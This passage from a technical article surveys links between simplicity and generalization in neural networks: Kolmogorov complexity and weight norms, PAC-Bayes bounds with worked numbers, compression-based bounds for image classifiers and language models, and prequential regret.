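The choice of language can also change which model counts as simplest. Suppose we take a language, add a one-bit command that prints the MNIST labels, and put one extra bit in front of every other program. The new language is still optimal in Kolmogorov's sense, but the MNIST labels now have a complexity of one bit. For a real data set, the preference for simple functions therefore depends on the choice of language, which the theory does not determine.

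*Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* (2026) treats description length and the learning coefficient as separate notions of simplicity. They differ, for example, in a model with one unknown score. If the true score is a simple fraction such as 1/2, a short program can specify it exactly, so $K(f)$ stops growing as the data grow. If the score's digits follow no pattern, the best program needs about $\tfrac12\log_2 n$ binary digits of it for $n$ data points, which matches the large-sample penalty for one parameter.

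### Small weights and simple weights

A follow-up shows that an ordinary penalty on the size of the weights is also related to Kolmogorov complexity. Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, studies transformers that apply the same layer repeatedly and whose weights are multiples of a fixed step $\delta$. Among all such networks that compute a function $f$, the smallest possible sum of squared weights satisfies

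$$\min \sum_i \frac{w_i^2}{\delta^2} \;\sim\; \frac{K(f)}{\log_2 K(f)},$$

where $\sim$ means that the ratio of the two sides tends to one as $K(f)$ grows. The logarithm appears because most of the information lies in which weights are non-zero. In a large network, the position of one non-zero weight can convey many bits.

The ratio may approach one very slowly. For a program of a million bits, the right side is about 50,000. With the matrix size in Musat's proof, storing that program takes about 376,000 non-zero weights.

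Musat's theorem, like that of Shaw and colleagues, describes only the best possible network. It also concerns a single weight vector, so it does not show that the KL term of a normal $q$ measures program length. Musat found partial evidence against extending the theorem to whole priors. If all weights are independent draws from one distribution, then as the network grows, either the probability of a small sum of squares goes to zero or almost none of the networks ever produce any output.

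In practice, penalties on weight size can also lead away from a correct solution. In *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning*, Lan, Chemla and Katzir (2024) examined a simple formal language, a set of strings defined by an exact rule. The network that follows the rule perfectly is not an optimum of the usual loss, even with an L1 or L2 penalty, but it is an optimum of an MDL objective. This is compatible with Musat's theorem, which compares only networks that compute the function exactly, whereas a training loss also allows a network to become slightly wrong in exchange for smaller weights.

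Abudy and co-workers reported a similar result in 2025 for recurrent networks on algorithmic tasks. According to Shaw and colleagues, training with penalties on weight size pushed the networks away from perfect starting weights, while training with the MDL objective did not. This objective is a two-part code that encodes each weight as a fraction, so a weight of 20 can take fewer bits than a weight of 0.4837, even though the L2 penalty on 20 is far larger. Unlike the variational code of Shaw and colleagues, the two-part code has no proven asymptotic guarantee. It is also not differentiable, so gradient descent cannot minimise it directly. The variational code is differentiable, but gradient descent still failed to find the short description in the parity experiment.

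## What a small KL term says about generalization

The hand-built parity network was right on strings twice as long as any in its training set, but its short description did not guarantee this. David McAllester introduced PAC-Bayes bounds (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") in the late 1990s. They turn a short description into a guarantee about new data if the new data come from the same source as the training data.

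Let $R(w)$ be the error rate of a network with weights $w$ on new examples, and $\hat R(w)$ its error rate on $n$ training examples. With probability at least $1-\delta$ over the draw of the training set, every distribution $q$ satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}_q[R(w)] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_q[\hat R(w)] + \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) + \ln(2\sqrt n/\delta)}{2n}} .$$

For $n = 60{,}000$ and $\delta = 0.05$, a KL term of 5,000 nats adds about 0.20 to the training error, and 50,000 nats adds about 0.65. Above roughly 120,000 nats, or two nats per example, the bound exceeds 1, the highest possible error rate, and is vacuous. The variational code that Blier and Ollivier found for MNIST took 22.2 kbits in total, so its KL term was at most 15,400 nats and could add at most 0.36. The measured test error was between 2% and 5%.

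### Why the bound holds

The proof starts from the inequality behind the ELBO. For any function $f$ of the weights,

$$\mathbb{E}_q[f(w)] \le \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) + \ln \mathbb{E}_p\big[e^{f(w)}\big].$$

If $f(w)$ is $\log p(D \mid w)$, this inequality implies that the ELBO never exceeds the log evidence. The PAC-Bayes proof instead sets $f(w) = n\,\mathrm{kl}(\hat R(w)\,\|\,R(w))$, where kl is the KL divergence between two coin flips with probabilities of heads $\hat R(w)$ and $R(w)$.

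1. For weights fixed in advance, $\hat R(w)$ is the average of $n$ independent results and rarely strays far from $R(w)$. The average of $e^{f(w)}$ over training sets is at most $2\sqrt n$.
2. The prior does not depend on the training set, so the same limit holds after averaging over the prior.
3. By Markov's inequality, $\mathbb{E}_p[e^{f(w)}]$ is therefore at most $2\sqrt n/\delta$ with probability at least $1-\delta$.
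4. The inequality above then limits the divergence between the two average error rates, for every $q$ at once:

$$\mathrm{kl}\big(\mathbb{E}_q[\hat R]\,\big\|\,\mathbb{E}_q[R]\big) \le \frac{\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) + \ln(2\sqrt n/\delta)}{n}.$$

The square-root form follows because $\mathrm{kl}(a\,\|\,b)$ is at least $2(a-b)^2$.

The argument has four conditions:

- The training examples and the new examples are independent draws from one distribution.
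- The loss lies between 0 and 1. The error rate qualifies, but the code length $-\log p(y \mid x, w)$ has no upper limit.
- The choice of prior does not use the training data.
- The network predicts with weights drawn from $q$. The bound does not cover a network that uses the means of $q$ instead.

The bound does not require the model to be true or $q$ to resemble the exact posterior. $q$ can come from an optimiser that stopped early, or from training with a rescaled KL term, as long as the bound includes the full KL divergence. Redundant weights loosen the bound but do not invalidate it.

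The condition on the prior allows some fitting. In *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, Dziugaite and Roy (2017) choose the prior's width during training from a list fixed in advance and add a penalty for the choice. At the width they started from, the penalty is about 12 nats. Hinton and van Camp had left out the corresponding penalty, as had Graves.

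### KL weights other than 1

The bound in step 4 is tighter than the square-root form when the training error is small, but it gives no explicit formula for the true error. Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026), in *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, use a nearly identical bound that does, at the price of an extra number $\lambda$:

$$\mathbb{E}_q[R] \le \frac{1}{1-e^{-\lambda/n}}\left[1 - \exp\left(-\frac{\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_q[\hat R] + \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) + \ln\frac{2+\sqrt{2n}}{\delta}}{n}\right)\right].$$

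For a given $\lambda$, the best $q$ minimises $n\,\mathbb{E}_q[\hat R] + (n/\lambda)\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$, so the KL term has weight $n/\lambda$ relative to the number of training errors. The bound holds for all positive $\lambda$ at once, so we can choose the value that makes it smallest.

With 60,000 examples, a KL term of 5,000 nats and a training error of 3%, the best KL weight is 0.56, which gives a bound of 0.154. A weight of 1 gives 0.170, and the square-root form gives 0.234. If the training error is 30% instead, the best weight is 1.17. A weight below 1 can therefore be right for a generalization bound even though it is wrong for a code length. However, these weights balance the KL term against training errors, not cross-entropy loss, so they don't explain why cold posteriors predict well.

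Hu and colleagues derive an adjustable coefficient for the KL term in a different way. They minimize the information that the model's weights store about the data while keeping the average misfit below a chosen limit. The coefficient depends on that limit.

### Stored information and the choice of prior

The information in that problem is the mutual information between weights and data, which is zero if the weights are independent of the training set. Let $q_D$ be the distribution that training produces from data set $D$, and let $\bar q$ be its average over all the data sets that might have come up. Writing

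$$\log\frac{q_D(w)}{p(w)} = \log\frac{q_D(w)}{\bar q(w)} + \log\frac{\bar q(w)}{p(w)}$$

and averaging over data sets and weights gives

$$\mathbb{E}_D\big[\mathrm{KL}(q_D\,\|\,p)\big] = I(w;D) + \mathrm{KL}(\bar q\,\|\,p).$$

The first term on the right is the mutual information. The second is the mismatch between the prior and $\bar q$, which is zero only if the two are equal. With any other prior, the average KL term exceeds the information stored about the data.

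The mismatch can be larger than the mutual information. In the earlier example with 99 measurements, suppose the true value is 0.5 and the prior is $N(0,1)$. Averaged over repeated data sets, the exact posterior's KL term is 1.94 nats, of which only 0.34 nats are mutual information. The other 1.59 nats are the mismatch, which arises because nearly every data set would move $q$ to the same small region around 0.5, where the prior has little of its probability. As the number of measurements grows, the mutual information approaches 0.35 nats, while the KL term keeps growing like $\tfrac12\ln n$.

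Nobody can use $\bar q$ as the prior in practice, because it depends on the unknown data distribution. Hu and colleagues approximated it with a mixture of variational posteriors, each trained on a resampled version of the training set. On the coloured MNIST digits, accuracy was 95.9% with a fixed prior, 96.1% with this mixture, and 97.1% with a version that updated the mixture continually. Such a prior depends on the training labels, so a PAC-Bayes bound would need an extra term to account for that dependence.

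### Bounds for image classifiers

Dziugaite and Roy computed the first non-vacuous bounds for trained networks with more weights than training examples. They trained a network with 600 hidden units and 471,000 weights on 55,000 MNIST images to tell the digits 0–4 from 5–9. They then fitted a mean-field normal $q$ around the trained weights by minimising the bound itself, with the prior centred on the random initial weights. The KL term was 5,144 nats, and the bound on the error was 16.1%. Networks drawn from $q$ had a test error of 3.4%.

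With random labels, the KL term was 201,131 nats and the bound was vacuous. The labels contained only about 38,000 nats, so $q$ also stored them very inefficiently. On the true labels, a network with 2.4 million weights still had a bound of 22.3%. Dziugaite and Roy suspect that symmetries and dependent weights make the bounds of larger networks looser than necessary.

In *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization*, Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2022) replaced the normal $q$ with a single compressed network, so the KL term is the length of that network's codeword. They trained networks in a random subspace, rounded the trained numbers to a few shared values, and encoded the result. The best MNIST network took 0.38 kB, or about 3 kbits.

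The table gives upper bounds on the test error, in percent, for three kinds of prior. The networks in the third column were pretrained on a different set of images.

| Data set | Prior fixed in advance | Prior centred on a pretrained network | Prior trained on part of the same data |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 11.6 | 9.0 | 1.4 |
| FashionMNIST (clothing) | 32.8 | 28.2 | 10.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 58.2 | 35.1 | 16.6 |
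| CIFAR-100 | 94.6 | 81.3 | 44.4 |
| ImageNet | 93.5 | – | 40.9 |

The bounds in the last column are by far the tightest, but they explain the least. Their priors are fitted to part of the training data, which is legitimate because the bound is computed only on the remaining examples. Lotfi and colleagues found that almost all the learning then happens while fitting the prior, and the KL term drops nearly to zero. The bound becomes an ordinary check on held-out data. It certifies that the network works but does not link this to a short description, because the KL term leaves out the bits needed to describe the prior.

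The fixed priors give more insight into why a network generalizes. When Lotfi and colleagues shuffled the CIFAR-10 labels, any network large enough to fit them took more bits to describe than the labels did, and every bound was 100%. Shuffling the pixels made convolutional networks much harder to compress, because they rely on neighbouring pixels being related, but made little difference to fully connected networks, which do not use that structure.

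### Bounds for language models

The words of a text are not independent, which violates the first condition. Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, therefore compare the loss on each token with its expected value given the preceding text, which does not require independence. But the resulting guarantee covers only new continuations of the training texts, not entirely new texts. They also mix a small amount of uniform guessing into the model's predictions to keep the loss bounded.

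For a model trained on 20 tokens per weight, a description at 3 bits per weight takes only 0.15 bits per token. In a worked example, the bound guarantees a loss no more than about 1.8 nats per token above a training loss of about 2, while random guessing gives a loss of 11. When evaluated on Pythia models with 4-bit weights, the bound improved with model size.

The guarantee applies to the rounded and smoothed model rather than to the original. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) likewise notes that an earlier bound for LLaMA 2 by Lotfi and co-workers covers only a version with 2-bit weights.

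Bounds for fine-tuning can be much tighter, because the pretrained model is part of the prior and only the change to it counts. Lamb and colleagues studied language models that judge whether another model's reply is safe. Their method, LoRA-GT, trains as few as one number per layer and stores them all with a common scale. For a judge with 8 billion weights and 32 layers, the smallest update takes 80 bits, or 91 if the code also marks where it ends.

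By the square-root formula, 91 bits add about 0.21 to the training error with 792 examples and 0.01 with 300,567. On the larger data set, LoRA-GT's bounds ranged from 17% to 23% for five judges, so most of each bound is the judge's training error. The guarantee no longer holds if the model being supervised or the mix of prompts changes.

Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, extended such bounds to reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. They trained a large update to Qwen3.5-4B, a model with 4 billion weights, and then trained a copy of the original model, using only a tiny update, to imitate the result. The bound counts only the tiny update as complexity, however many bits the search for it involved. In mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries, the guaranteed accuracy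 was 6–11 percentage points below the measured accuracy and 9–51 points above the original model's.

A pretrained model is a valid prior only if its pretraining data did not contain the examples used to compute the bound, which is hard to check.

### Prequential regret and the generalization gap

A prequential code sends no weights, so its length does not fit directly into a PAC-Bayes bound. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* looks for a link through the regret, which here means the prequential code length minus the code length of the same labels under the final network. Given the images $x$ and labels $y$, the main theorem states that

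$$\mathbb{E}[\text{regret}] \;\ge\; I(w; y \mid x) + \mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q_{\text{preq}})\big],$$

where $P$ is the true distribution of the labels and $Q_{\text{preq}}$ is the one the prequential code uses. The mutual information is the average KL term under the best possible prior, so the regret bounds a description length of the weights without anyone having to know that prior.

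The theorem requires the final network to give its training labels at least as high a probability as they would get from an observer who knew only the images, the trained weights and how training works. This condition is plausible near interpolation, where the network fits almost every label, if many different labellings would have led to the same weights. It fails for networks that underfit, and it can fail if the observer could work out the exact training labels from the weights. Nobody can test the condition directly for a real network.

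Even where the theorem holds, we may learn little from it about the weights. The mutual information cannot exceed the entropy of the labels given the images, which is small when people nearly always agree on what an image shows. Most of the regret then comes from the second term, which measures how badly the network predicted while it was still learning.

The paper also derives generalization bounds for a random split of a fixed collection into training and test examples, but these bounds cannot rule out any level of test error. The code behind them has to specify which examples are in the training set. With 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images, this takes about 39,000 bits, the logarithm of the number of possible splits. Each split has a probability of one over the number of possible splits, which is too high for the bounds to rule out even the most misleading split. A network with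 zero regret and no training errors could still be wrong on every test image.

The experiments provide better evidence. Across 540 residual networks trained on CIFAR-10 with different depths, batch sizes and weight decay, regret correlated with the generalization gap at 0.92, whether the gap was in loss or in error rate. The calculation left out networks with a training accuracy of 85% or less. An estimate of the mutual information between weights and data had correlations of only 0.25 and 0.08 with the two gaps. For 99 networks on CIFAR-100, regret's correlations were also above 0.9. Three of these networks, all with strong weight decay and a training accuracy below 25%, had negative regret, which cannot bound a description length.

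Part of the correlation between the regret and the gap in loss comes from how the two are computed. Each block of labels in a prequential code serves as a small held-out set. In the CIFAR-10 runs, the last block contained about an eighth of the labels, and the network used to encode it had trained on all the others. Both quantities also subtract the final training loss. The regret is therefore a useful predictor that needs no separate test set, but this does not show that the networks generalized because their weights had a short description.

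### Good networks with long descriptions

Ordinary LoRA updates can generalize without a small KL term. On the data set with 300,567 examples, Lamb and colleagues found that LoRA's test error was 2.1 to 6.7 percentage points lower than LoRA-GT's. But the LoRA updates took between 0.8 and 28 million bits, and all of LoRA's bounds were vacuous.

One reply is that these networks may have much shorter descriptions that nobody has found. Zhu and colleagues' results partly support this, since their tiny updates were on average about 15,000 times more compressible than the large ones and kept 84–97% of the accuracy. Finzi and colleagues argue similarly for whole language models. From the loss curves of the Pythia models, they estimate that the information in the weights grows only as the square root of the number of weights.

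A bound obtained by compressing a network covers only the compressed copy, which computes a different function from the original. The claim that a network has a shorter description is also hard to refute, because failing to find one does not show that none exists. Lotfi and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds favour networks with fewer weights, although larger ones tend to generalize better. They claim that compressibility implies generalization but make "no claims about the reverse direction".
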